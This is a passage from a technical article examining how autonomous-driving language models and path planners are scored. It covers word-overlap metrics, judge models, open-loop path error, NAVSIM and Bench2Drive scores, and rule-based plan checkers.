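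CIDEr's weighting doesn't help much, because words like "left" and "red" are common in driving data. *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a question-answering test from the British self-driving company Wayve, includes an example in which the traffic lights are green in the reference answer but red in the model's. CIDEr gives the model's answer 329, close to the average of 362 for answers written by people. When the reference is "None" and the model's answer is that no cars are driving in its direction, the score is 0.11.

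Another option is to compare embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of each sentence. But *Robusto-2* (2026) points out that low similarity can mean either that two answers make opposite claims or that they are about different things.

Sima and colleagues warned that word-overlap scores can miss differences in meaning, so they added a score from a GPT model to DriveLM's metrics. *Cross-Stage Coherence in Hierarchical Driving VQA* (2026) still reports the word-overlap scores BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr for DriveLM answers, but it also checks whether a model's answers contradict one another about traffic lights, pedestrians or the car's own actions.

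### Why the fine-tuned model leads

Xie and colleagues scored the same DriveBench replies with ROUGE-L and with a judge model. Replies with a ROUGE-L of about 0.2 received widely different judge scores. The two methods also ranked the models differently, as the planning results below show. Both scores are out of 100.

| Model | ROUGE-L, clean | ROUGE-L, blank | Judge, clean | Judge, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
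| DriveLM-Agent | 53.12 | 46.83 | 68.71 | 65.24 |
| Dolphins | 12.90 | 14.82 | 52.91 | 60.98 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 12.26 | 13.17 | 61.30 | 53.35 |
| GPT-4o | 6.54 | 6.42 | 75.75 | 73.21 |

DriveLM-Agent's score on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, was about eight times GPT-4o's, but its judge score was seven points lower. Xie and colleagues attribute the higher ROUGE-L score to the answer template DriveLM-Agent learned in fine-tuning. DriveLM-Agent's results with blank images support this explanation, as it still scored seven times as high on ROUGE-L as GPT-4o did with real images.

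One 24-word reference answer in DriveBench gives an action (keep going at the same speed), a reason (no safety issue) and a probability (high). A model that has learned this template might reply, "The action is to brake suddenly. The reason is that there is a safety issue, and the probability is high." This reply recommends the wrong action but shares 17 words with the reference in the same order, so its ROUGE-L score is 0.77.

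GPT-4o also loses points for length. Even if a 200-word reply contained all 24 reference words in order, it would score only 48/224, or 0.21. A low ROUGE-L score may therefore mean that a reply is wrong, worded differently from the reference, or long.

### Grading with a rubric

A judge model can recognise that "a vehicle in front" and "the car ahead" mean the same thing. Xie and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo score each reply in several categories, using a rubric and the reference answer. The planning rubric gives up to 40 points for the action, 20 for the reasoning, 15 for the stated probability, 15 for context and safety, and 10 for being clear and concise.

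The judge's score depends heavily on what else the prompt contains. In one example, the model under test replied that a large truck was partly blocking the road and that the car should slow down or stop, but the reference answer was to keep going at the same speed. When the prompt left out the question, the judge gave the reply 86 points, including 35 of the 40 for the action. The score fell to 65 when Xie and colleagues added the question, and to 60 when they also added a description of the object.

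Xie and colleagues present the lower scores as more accurate, but even the last score includes half the points for the action, although the reply contradicts the reference. If a truck was blocking the road, slowing down may have been better than the reference answer, but a judge without the image cannot check whether one was there.

The published score sheets also contain repeated scores. The five numbers that add up to 86 appear in the same order for a reply in another scene. In two further scenes, four models listed the important objects and received 60, 60, 58 and 40 points, and each model's points in every category were the same in both scenes. These are selected examples and GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, but the repetition suggests that the judge was partly defaulting to scores it often produces.

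### Points for fluent wrong answers

The rubric for those object lists allows 20 points for being clear and concise and 10 for grammar. GPT-4o's list earned 25 of its 60 points in these two categories. Another 15 came from "action alignment", although the list proposed no action and the rubric requires a zero in that case. So 40 of the 60 points did not depend on whether GPT-4o named the right objects. The judge was usually stricter, since GPT-4o averaged only 28.9 on the open perception questions.

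Under the planning rubric, a reply with the wrong action can still earn up to 60 points. In one example, the reference answer was to keep going. Qwen2-VL-72B mistook a motorcycle for a stop sign and advised stopping, which earned 43 points. With a blank image, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary and advised slowing down or stopping, which earned 77. The judge gave the first reply 10 points for its action and the second 30, though the two wrong actions were much the same.

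Average scores have similar problems. Xie and colleagues find that judge scores generally agree well with accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where the rubric gives 50 points for the right choice. But when the perception images were blank, InternVL2's accuracy fell by 33 percentage points while its judge score rose from 46.6 to 52.5. LLaVA-NeXT chose correctly 34.5% of the time without images, so it should have averaged at least 17 points, but it averaged 4.2. Either the judge did not follow the rubric, or the program that measured accuracy read some replies differently.

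### LingoQA's trained judge

Marcu and colleagues trained a small model, Lingo-Judge, solely to mark answers. LingoQA's test set has 500 questions about 100 short driving videos, with two human reference answers to each question. Lingo-Judge receives the question, one reference and the tested model's reply, and estimates the probability that the reply is correct. It does this for both references and keeps the higher probability.

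Marcu and colleagues built their automatic scorer by fine-tuning DeBERTa-V3, a general language model, on replies from early driving models that people had marked as right or wrong. They then added corrected examples where it made mistakes. On replies kept out of training, it agreed with people 95% of the time. A full evaluation took about 10 seconds, compared with more than 13 minutes for GPT-4.

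Lingo-Judge ranked 17 systems (15 models and two groups of people) by average score in nearly the same order as human raters did, with a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, of 0.95. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, was 0.993. The human groups scored far above every model, which could inflate this figure, but it is still about 0.97 for the 15 models alone.

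GPT-4's Spearman correlation was almost as high, at 0.941, and 17 systems are too few to show a real difference between the two. The comparison may also understate how well GPT-4 can grade, because it was prompted to be a "compassionate" grader and give points for partly correct answers.

A high correlation between system averages does not mean that individual verdicts are reliable. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of replies. A system whose true accuracy is $p$ then receives an average score of

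$$0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p .$$

A judge that gets one verdict in five wrong, for correct and incorrect answers alike, can still rank systems perfectly. Systems with true accuracies of 30%, 60% and 90% would score 38%, 56% and 74%, a correlation of 1. In the LingoQA study, even CIDEr had a Pearson correlation of 0.878 with human ratings, despite giving a high score to an answer that confused red and green lights. These errors matter if developers use the judge to find a model's dangerous replies or to select training data, because both tasks depend on individual verdicts.

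The correlation also comes mostly from replies that resemble the short answers in LingoQA's own data, so it doesn't cover other styles of reply. Marcu and colleagues tested those separately.

| Model | Correct, by people | Correct, by Lingo-Judge | Verdicts that match people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingoQA's own model | 57.1% | 60.8% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4V, asked to be concise | 56.7% | 59.6% | 81.6% |
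| LLaVA, asked to be concise | 39.0% | 49.4% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA, no style instruction | 28.3% | 41.8% | 78.1% |
| FUYU | 17.7% | 45.4% | 64.9% |

Lingo-Judge scored FUYU, which gives long and mostly wrong answers, higher than LLaVA prompted without a style instruction, although people found LLaVA correct far more often. Marcu and colleagues caution that Lingo-Judge may not work on new questions, because its training questions came from the LingoQA test set.

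### Checks on newer judges

Developers disagree about whether Lingo-Judge is still good enough. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) replaces it with Qwen-Plus after finding that Lingo-Judge scored "leniently and inconsistently across scenarios". However, Qwen-Plus belongs to the same family as the model the paper introduces, and a judge may favour replies similar to its own. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) keeps Lingo-Judge to test compressed versions of Alpamayo 1.5 but uses no style instructions, so the absolute scores may be unreliable. Comparisons between versions of the same model should be more reliable if compression doesn't change the style of the replies.

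*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents DashBench, a test of unusual road situations, and compares several judges with human verdicts on 100 replies. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.96, which is also the best result for a newer judge. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. With "yes" and "no" verdicts about equally common, 0.96 means about two disagreements in 100.

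This is good evidence that a capable judge can decide whether a driving answer matches a reference. But the sample is small, so two disagreements in 100 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 7%. Choosing the best of several judges on the same 100 replies also makes the winner look slightly better than it is.

Five repeated runs with DeepSeek-V3 gave nearly the same average scores, but a consistent judge can still repeat the same mistake. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which is not about driving, two small judge models agreed with each other more than with people. Their correlations with human ratings were only 0.28 and 0.34, and they scored answers 23 and 10 points too high on average.

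Complex grading is harder to validate than a yes-or-no verdict. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) follows a protocol in which GPT-4o-mini grades reasoning on twelve scales, including risk assessment, repetition and missing details. If all twelve count equally, misjudging a risk lowers the grade no more than repeating a phrase. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) uses GLM-4.7 to grade answers to open questions about what would happen if a scene changed, and had three researchers score answers without seeing the model's marks. It concludes that GLM-4.7 is a reliable substitute for experts, but describes the check as small.

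Newer work also finds that judge models agree with people more closely when ranking systems than when marking single answers. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a test of local knowledge, a Llama judge's scores for whole systems correlated with people's at above 0.95 in most conditions. For single answers, the correlations of judge models were around 0.6 to 0.8.

A validation study for driving should also report how well a judge detects bad answers, since a judge can miss them and still have high overall agreement when most answers are harmless. *DriveJudge* (2026) does this for scores of driving behaviour, using 1,083 human-labelled examples and a separate measure for detecting failures. The same approach would work for judges of text.

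### Fixed answers where possible

The simplest improvement is to ask questions with a fixed set of answers, such as "left", "straight", "right" and "cannot tell". A program can then mark the reply without a judge, and neither grammar nor length affects the score.

Answer options give information away. Asking whether the police officer is signalling "stop" or "go" reveals that there is an officer, when detecting the officer may be the hard part. Some questions therefore have to stay open. Test designers could break their reference answers into separate facts, such as the object, its movement and the required action, and have a judge give a yes-or-no verdict on each. People would need to write the facts and check a sample of the verdicts, repeating the check for every new judge or style of reply. This takes time, as collecting human ratings for the LingoQA study took several days.

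### Weighting errors by harm

Ordinary accuracy treats every error alike. *Natural Language Understanding and Inference with MLLM in Visual Question Answering* (2024), a general survey, argues that scores should penalise some errors more than others, though it means how far an answer is from the truth, not how much physical harm it could do. For driving, a score could be the average harm

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(y_i,\hat{y}_i),$$

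where $y_i$ is the correct answer, $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer and $w$ the weight of the error, which is zero for a correct answer. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong. One advises stopping when the road is clear, with a weight of 1, and the other advises going when it should stop, with a weight of 20. Both are 90% accurate, but their average harm is 0.1 and 2.0.

DriveBench's judge can score potentially dangerous advice above overly cautious advice. In one example, GPT-4o advised keeping speed and preparing to steer right. The judge gave this answer 86 points, although Xie and colleagues say that turning right there could cause a collision. The same judge gave 75 points to needlessly cautious advice on an empty road.

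Reasonable people will disagree about how to weight errors. An unnecessary stop, for example, is a nuisance in a car park but dangerous on a motorway. Publishing the number of each kind of error would let others apply their own weights, much as separate accuracies for "yes" and "no" show which answer a model is biased towards. Weighted scores are also noisier. If a model makes 20 dangerous errors in 1,000 questions, its average over many such tests could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 31. Narrowing that range requires many more questions about dangerous situations, which are hard to collect.

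### Credit only above the blank-image score

A score can also subtract what a model would get without using the picture. Let $A$ be its accuracy with images and $b$ its accuracy with blank ones. Its credit is then

$$C = \frac{A-b}{1-b},$$

which is 0 if the image adds nothing and 1 if every answer is right. On LingoQA, a text-only model scored 38.8%, while LingoQA's own model, built on the same language model, scored 60.8%. Its credit is 36%.

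Refusals can inflate a model's credit. On DriveBench's multiple-choice perception questions, GPT-4o's credit is about zero and Qwen2-VL-72B's is 48%, but some of Qwen2-VL-72B's failures on black images were probably refusals. A developer could raise a model's credit by training it to refuse to answer when the image is black, without improving its use of real images.

One remedy is to set $b$ to the higher of the blank-image score and the score of the best fixed answer. Always answering "Going ahead" scores 50% on these questions, so Qwen2-VL-72B's credit falls to 20%. Testers could also replace each image with one from another scene, so that the model can't detect the test from a black image. They would have to check that the replacement doesn't support the same answer.

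This method at least doubles the computation, because the model has to answer every question with and without its image. It also needs larger test sets. With 200 questions, Qwen2-VL-72B's credit of 20% could be anywhere from about 6% to 34%, and halving that margin would take about 800 questions. The answers to some questions, such as what a road sign means, should not depend on the image. A model may properly have learned them from text, so these questions need a separate score.

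## How driving scores misjudge planned paths

A program can score a planned path without a judge model because the path is a list of coordinates. But the most common score, average displacement error (ADE), has much the same fault as scoring text by counting shared words. It measures how closely a plan matches one recorded drive, and doesn't account for what the differences would do on the road.

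Suppose the recorded car passed a cyclist at 30 km/h with one metre to spare. One plan runs a metre closer to the cyclist at every step and hits them. Another follows the recorded line exactly but a metre behind, about an eighth of a second late. Both have an ADE of 1 metre. A third plan moves into the empty lane alongside and gives the cyclist the most room, but its ADE might be 3 metres, so it would rank last. Xu and colleagues, who present Waymo's rare-scene dataset, object to ADE because several paths are often reasonable and the recording contains only one.

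### Planning without cameras

Planners that use no camera images can also score well on ADE. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents AD-MLP, a small network that takes only 21 numbers as input. Twelve give the car's position and heading at four past moments, six give its velocity and acceleration, and three encode a command to go left, straight or right. On nuScenes, its average path error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, the best camera-based planner in the paper's results.

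The ego-status shortcut works because a car can't change its speed or direction much in a moment. If the car is accelerating at 0.5 metres per second squared and a planner assumes constant speed, the plan is off by only 0.25 metres after one second and 2.25 metres after three. A planner that also knows the acceleration avoids most of that error. AD-MLP's error was 0.97 metres with past positions alone, 0.49 with acceleration added and 0.35 with velocity as well.

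The command reduced the error to 0.29 metres, but it contained information about the path to be predicted. Following common practice on nuScenes, Zhai and colleagues set the command to "left" or "right" whenever the recorded car moved more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) removed the past positions and compared the resulting network, Ego-MLP, with two camera-based planners, VAD and UniAD. It also measured how often the planned paths crossed a kerb.

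| Planner | Ego status | Path error | Collisions | Kerb crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank images | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

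VAD's path error was far lower with ego status and blank images than with real images and no ego status. When Li and colleagues halved the speed in VAD's input without changing the images, the error rose from 0.37 to 3.19 metres. A planner without ego status has to estimate its speed from the cameras, and a 10% error at 30 km/h produces an ADE of about 1.5 metres over three seconds, even with perfect steering. Path error on these scenes therefore mostly measures how accurate the planner's speed information is.

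The images still mattered to VAD. Without them, its kerb crossings rose by half and its collisions by more than half, but its path error rose by only nine centimetres.

These results are now dated, and they concern planners without a language model. Li and colleagues classed 73.9% of nuScenes as straight driving, and later tests removed many such easy scenes. *NAVSIM* (2024), a test that uses real recordings from nuPlan, dropped every scene in which holding speed and direction scored above 80 out of 100. On the remaining scenes, a network given only ego status scored 65.6, while planners with cameras or other sensors scored 83.4 to 84.0. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop test that rebuilds real traffic in simulation, AD-MLP completed only 1% of its drives successfully. It also had the highest path error there, so even open-loop error is more informative when the scenes are hard.

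A planner that ignores its cameras can still do well in closed-loop tests if the traffic is easy enough. In Song and colleagues' experiments, a VLA planned about as well without images as with them, even in closed loop.

### Collisions and kerbs

Researchers often report a collision rate alongside the path error. On nuScenes, the scoring program places a box the size of the car at each planned point and checks whether it overlaps another road user. Zhai and colleagues found that the common version of this program rounds positions to a grid of half-metre squares, which makes about 2% of the recorded human drives count as collisions. Planners routinely score well below 2%, so the program presumably skips the frames where the human drive counts as a collision, which would leave out some of the closest encounters.

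The differences between planners are also tiny. AD-MLP's collision rate was 0.19% and VAD's was 0.14%, a gap of two or three cases among 4,819.

A planner can lower its collision rate by creating another danger. UniAD's final step adjusts its path to avoid other road users. Li and colleagues found that this step reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised kerb crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. The researchers also set VAD's speed input to zero. It then planned to stay almost still, and its kerb crossings halved while its collisions rose to 7.98%. A score for planned paths therefore has to combine several conditions.

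### NAVSIM's rule-based score

NAVSIM combines five. It gives the planner the sensor data for one moment and takes a four-second path in return. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of the car along that path, updating ten times a second, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. A program computes five sub-scores between 0 and 1 and combines them into the PDM score, named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model:

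$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}.$$

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress along the route relative to what the rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC is 1 if the car always keeps a safe time gap to a possible collision, and C measures comfort. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

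In the cyclist example, the plan that hits the cyclist has an NC of zero, so this formula gives it a score of zero. The plan that runs a metre behind loses about 3% of its progress, so it scores about 99 if it keeps a safe gap and drives smoothly. The lane change can also score close to 100, because the formula does not use the recorded path.

The original version of the scoring rules ignores traffic lights and stop signs, and it doesn't penalize the planner when another vehicle hits the car from behind. *NAVSIM* suggests this is why a planner with only forward cameras scored as well as planners with a 360-degree view. The scoring program also needs labels for every object, but Xu and colleagues point out that a flock of birds has no clear outline from which to calculate a time to collision.

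They add that a driver may have good reason to leave the road in an emergency. NAVSIM halves a plan's score if it hits a stationary object but sets it to zero if it leaves the drivable area. A plan that hits debris can therefore outscore one that swerves onto the verge to avoid it.

### Accumulating error and reactions

Each NAVSIM path starts from where a human driver actually was, so the test can't show what happens after the planner's own mistakes. A simple model shows why this matters. Let $e_k$ be the car's sideways distance from its proper line after $k$ plans, $b$ the new error that each plan adds, and $g$ the share of the existing error that remains after the next plan:

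$$e_{k+1} = g\,e_k + b .$$

Two planners can each add an error $b$ of 0.1 metres per plan and still drift by different amounts. If $g$ is 0.8, the planner corrects a fifth of its offset each time, and the error levels off at $b/(1-g)$, or 0.5 metres. If $g$ is 1.1, the unfamiliar view makes the next plan slightly worse, and the car is 5.7 metres off after 20 plans. An open-loop test puts the car back on the human driver's line before every plan, so it measures $b$, which is the same for both planners, but not $g$. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats open-loop scores as auxiliary evidence because they cannot measure recovery.

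Small delays can build up in the same way. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that drives slightly too slowly. It loses about 2% of its progress over four seconds, but on a longer route it could miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time.

Replayed traffic causes a separate error because recorded cars don't react to the plan. A plan that cuts in front of another car can pass as safe even if it would force a real driver to brake hard. A safe merge can also fail, because the recorded car won't slow down to make room as a real driver might. It isn't clear how much this affects scores overall. When *NAVSIM* swapped replayed cars for reacting ones in a separate closed-loop simulator, the link between the PDM score and the closed-loop result barely changed.

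### Displaced views in NAVSIM v2

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) presents NAVSIM v2, which is designed to test recovery without a full simulation. Before any planner is tested, software reconstructs each recorded scene in three dimensions and renders camera views from other positions the car might have reached four seconds later. These positions are up to two metres to either side of the human driver's position and at five-metre intervals along the road.

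The planner first produces a path from the real images and then one from each synthetic view. Let $s_1$ be the score of the first path, $\hat{x}$ the point where it ended, and $s_2^i$ the score from the synthetic view at position $x^i$. The combined score is

$$s = s_1\,\frac{\sum_i w^i s_2^i}{\sum_i w^i},\qquad w^i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Views near the planner's endpoint therefore get the most weight. With Cao and colleagues' setting of $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, and assuming they measure distance in metres, a view half a metre from the endpoint has 29% of the weight of one exactly on it, and a view a metre away has less than 1%, so one or two views usually determine the second part of the score.

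The score for each path, EPDMS, extends the original formula:

$$\mathrm{EPDMS} = \mathrm{NC}\cdot\mathrm{DAC}\cdot\mathrm{DDC}\cdot\mathrm{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{LK}+2\,\mathrm{HC}+2\,\mathrm{EC}}{16}.$$

DDC and TLC cover driving direction and traffic lights, LK covers lane keeping, and HC and EC cover comfort. The program waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene. This allows a justified swerve around an obstacle, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it can also excuse bad driving. Other cars now react to the planner's car, but only by simple rules that keep them on their lane's centre line. Pedestrians still follow the recording.

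The test is much harder than its predecessor. On the March 2026 leaderboard, a network given only ego status scored 14.1, and the best planner with sensors scored 54.5. Even a rule-based planner given the true positions of everything around it scored only 56.6. Some papers report EPDMS values near 90. Wang and colleagues, for example, list 90.1 for the planner SparseDriveV2. Those values were presumably computed on the older, easier scenes without the synthetic views, and Cao and colleagues discourage computing EPDMS that way.

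Rendering alone could lower scores, so Cao and colleagues tested a planner trained only on real images. Replacing real views with synthetic ones from the same position reduced its accuracy at mapping its surroundings from 46.0 to 37.6, but its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. Moving to the displaced positions then cut the planning score to 44.2, while mapping accuracy barely fell further. They conclude that the displacement, not the rendering, lowered the planning score. This is good evidence that planners struggle to recover from small deviations. But a planner that relies heavily on ego status would also be insensitive to poor rendering, so the result is weaker evidence that the images are realistic enough for a planner that relies on them.

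### Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive closes the loop completely. The planner drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, covering 44 kinds of situation. If $\mathrm{RC}_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes and each infraction $j$ carries a penalty factor $p_j^{(i)}$, the driving score over $n$ routes is

$$\mathrm{DS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{RC}_i\prod_j p_j^{(i)} .$$

The penalty factors Wang and colleagues list include 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50, the same as one that stops safely halfway. The success rate is stricter, because a route counts as a success only if the car arrives in time and breaks no traffic rule (*DriveDPO*, 2025).

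The simulator introduces errors too. Its traffic follows programmed rules, and its streets are computer graphics, so a planner may fail because the images look unfamiliar, or succeed without being able to interpret a real street. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that results depend on the controller that turns a path into steering and braking, and on chance events in each run. Wang and colleagues estimate that the driving score varies by about five points between runs of the same model.

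Scoring options can change the result even more. On Bench2Drive, the planner Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 when slow driving counted against the driving score and 73.86 when the benchmark reported slow driving separately.

Because real recordings and simulators have different weaknesses, some developers test on both. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on how driving VLAs use language, tests its model on three benchmarks in the CARLA simulator and on NAVSIM, which uses real camera images.

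### Human ratings of rare scenes

Waymo used human judgement for rare scenes, where labels and fixed rules are least dependable. Expert raters looked at a critical moment in each recording and scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. At least one path had to score above 6. The Rater Feedback Score measures how closely a planner's path matches the paths the raters preferred.

This allows for more than one good answer, and raters can approve a swerve onto the verge or judge the danger from an unlabelled object. But three paths can't cover every sensible response, so a good plan unlike all of them may score badly. Scoring by closeness to a path also brings back part of the problem with ADE, because a plan that deviates only slightly from a highly rated path could still hit a cyclist. The test is still open-loop, so raters never judge how the planner would recover from its own errors.

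Xu and colleagues released the ratings for the 479 validation segments but withheld those for the test set, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test ratings.

### How well open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving

Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. Average displacement error (ADE) had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. A single-stage rule-based score had a correlation of 0.83, and their two-stage version reached 0.89. The two-stage test needed an average of 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 in the simulator.

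The two scores agree partly because the PDM score is largely a reimplementation of nuPlan's closed-loop score. The 83 planners also received the true positions of nearby objects and a detailed map instead of camera images, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether the PDM score predicts failures that begin with misreading an image, which are the main concern with VLMs.

Wang and colleagues at Bosch compared published NAVSIM and Bench2Drive results for camera- or lidar-based planners. Only eight planners had results on both benchmarks. The table gives the rank correlation of each open-loop measure with the driving score.

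| Open-loop measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| PDM score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |
| Path error (seven planners) | −0.36 |

The correlation between path error and driving quality should be negative, because lower error should go with better driving. The published value of −0.36 seems to be a miscalculation, since the paper's own data give about −0.14. Neither value differs reliably from zero.

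With eight planners, the true correlation for the PDM score could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. The ranges for progress and collisions overlap widely, so the data don't establish that progress is the better predictor. Collision scores varied too little to be of much use as a predictor, since all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5. The driving score also starts from the share of the route completed, which favours any measure of progress.

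The planner SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight and ranked third on NAVSIM but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to penalties for slow, overcautious driving. This is doubtful because two planners that made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM scored seven to nine points higher on Bench2Drive, and the paper says its version of the driving score does not penalize slow driving. Differences between the models that the original teams ran on each test, or ordinary variation between runs, could also have changed the rankings.

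Open-loop scores may be more dependable for comparing versions of one model. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as developers added data and computing power, but only within one family of models. Open-loop tests would then be useful for daily development but much less useful for choosing between different designs.

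Both comparisons use a simulator as the standard of good driving, and Cao and colleagues say they don't claim a correlation with the performance of real vehicles. A high open-loop score is therefore moderate evidence of good simulated driving. Neither comparison measures how well open-loop scores or simulated driving predict crashes on the road.

### Planners with and without language

By these scores, VLAs have no clear lead over planners without a language model. The table combines results from Wang and colleagues and from Tang and colleagues, all published by mid-2026.

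| Planner | Uses language | NAVSIM v1 | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | No | 92.0 | 89.15 | 70.0% |
| HiP-AD | No | not given | 86.77 | 69.1% |
| DriveSuprim | No | 93.5 | 83.02 | 60.0% |
| SimLingo | Yes | not given | 86.02 | 67.3% |
| ORION | Yes | not given | 77.74 | 54.6% |
| ReCogDrive | Yes | 90.8 | not given | not given |
| AdaThinkDrive | Yes | 90.3 | not given | not given |

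SimLingo, the best VLA here on Bench2Drive, is three points behind SparseDriveV2 on driving score and six routes behind on success. Both gaps could be due to chance, but ORION's 11-point deficit is too large for that. On NAVSIM, DriveSuprim, the best planner without language, leads the best VLA by 2.7 points. Chance in training is unlikely to explain this lead, since three training runs of one NAVSIM baseline differed by only 1.1 points. But DriveSuprim also uses a large image encoder, which may account for its lead. The top planners have little room left to improve on this test, as the human drivers scored 94.8.

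Researchers would have to train the same planner with and without language to isolate its effect. They would also need scenes where general knowledge might help, such as one where an officer overrules a green light. A good path score is not evidence of understanding, because Chembu and colleagues found that models with accurate paths were no better at explaining what caused the car's behaviour.

### Averages that hide rare failures

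All these tests report a mean over many scenes, which can improve even as dangerous failures become more common. Suppose a test has 990 ordinary scenes and 10 dangerous ones. A planner's old version scores 90 in every scene except two of the dangerous ones, where it crashes and scores zero. The new version drives a little more smoothly and scores 92 in most scenes, but it crashes and scores zero in six of the dangerous ones.

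$$\text{Old: } \frac{990\times 90+8\times 90}{1000}=89.8 \qquad \text{New: } \frac{990\times 92+4\times 92}{1000}=91.4$$

The average rises by 1.6 points although the number of crashes has tripled.

More generally, if dangerous scenes make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the test and the score in them falls by $d$, an improvement of $\varepsilon d/(1-\varepsilon)$ in the ordinary scenes cancels the loss. Waymo's rare scenes make up about 0.03% of driving. In a test with that mix, a planner could crash in every rare scene, dropping its score there from 90 to 0, and a gain of 0.027 points in the other scenes would leave its average unchanged.

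An overall collision rate can also hide an improvement. Li and colleagues trained a simple planner to recognise the road layout as well as plan a path. Its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% when driving straight. Because only about 13% of the test scenes were turns, the overall rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would have discarded a change that made turning safer, and would not have known to investigate the extra collisions when driving straight.

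Multiplying each route's score by a crash penalty doesn't solve this, because the scores are then averaged across routes. On Bench2Drive, a planner that finishes all 220 routes but hits a pedestrian on 11 of them scores 97.5, while one that hits nobody but stops 5% short of the destination on every route scores 95.

Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the sub-scores along with the total. Counts of each kind of failure in each kind of scene would be even more useful, but only if the test includes enough dangerous scenes. In the example, two equally safe planners could by chance crash in two and six of the ten dangerous scenes. With 100 dangerous scenes, 20 crashes against 60 would leave no reasonable doubt that the planner with fewer crashes was safer in such scenes.

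## Checks and fallbacks around the model

A planner with a good average score can still plan a few dangerous paths, so developers often put a plan checker between the planner and the vehicle's controls. The checker applies a few fixed rules to the proposed path and a description of the surroundings, then either passes the path or substitutes a safer one. Nobody can list in advance every way a language-based planner might go wrong, but a checker only has to recognise certain results, such as a path that hits another car or leaves the road.

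### What a plan checker does

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned planner with a rule-based one. Each proposes a path, and a shared verifier predicts where other road users will be by assuming that they keep their current speed and direction. It discards any path on which the car would cause a collision within two seconds. A scoring function chooses between the paths that remain. If none remain, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared.

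Whether two seconds is enough depends on speed, grip and delay. Let $H$ be how far ahead the checker looks in seconds, $\delta$ the delay before the brakes act and $a$ the deceleration. A car at speed $v$ can stop before a stationary obstacle $H$ seconds away if

$$v\delta + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le vH, \qquad\text{or}\qquad v \le 2a(H-\delta).$$

If the car brakes immediately at 8 metres per second squared, the limit is 115 km/h. If a slippery road halves that deceleration and braking starts half a second late, the limit drops to 43 km/h. Above the limit, the checker can apply its rule correctly and still reject the path too late.

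In nuPlan's closed-loop simulator, each planner alone caused 25 at-fault collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the combined system caused 16. The simulator supplies the positions of other road users, so the test doesn't cover perception errors. The verifier doesn't check whether a path crosses the road edge or goes the wrong way. The scoring function penalises both, but if only one path passes the collision check, the car takes it, however low its score.

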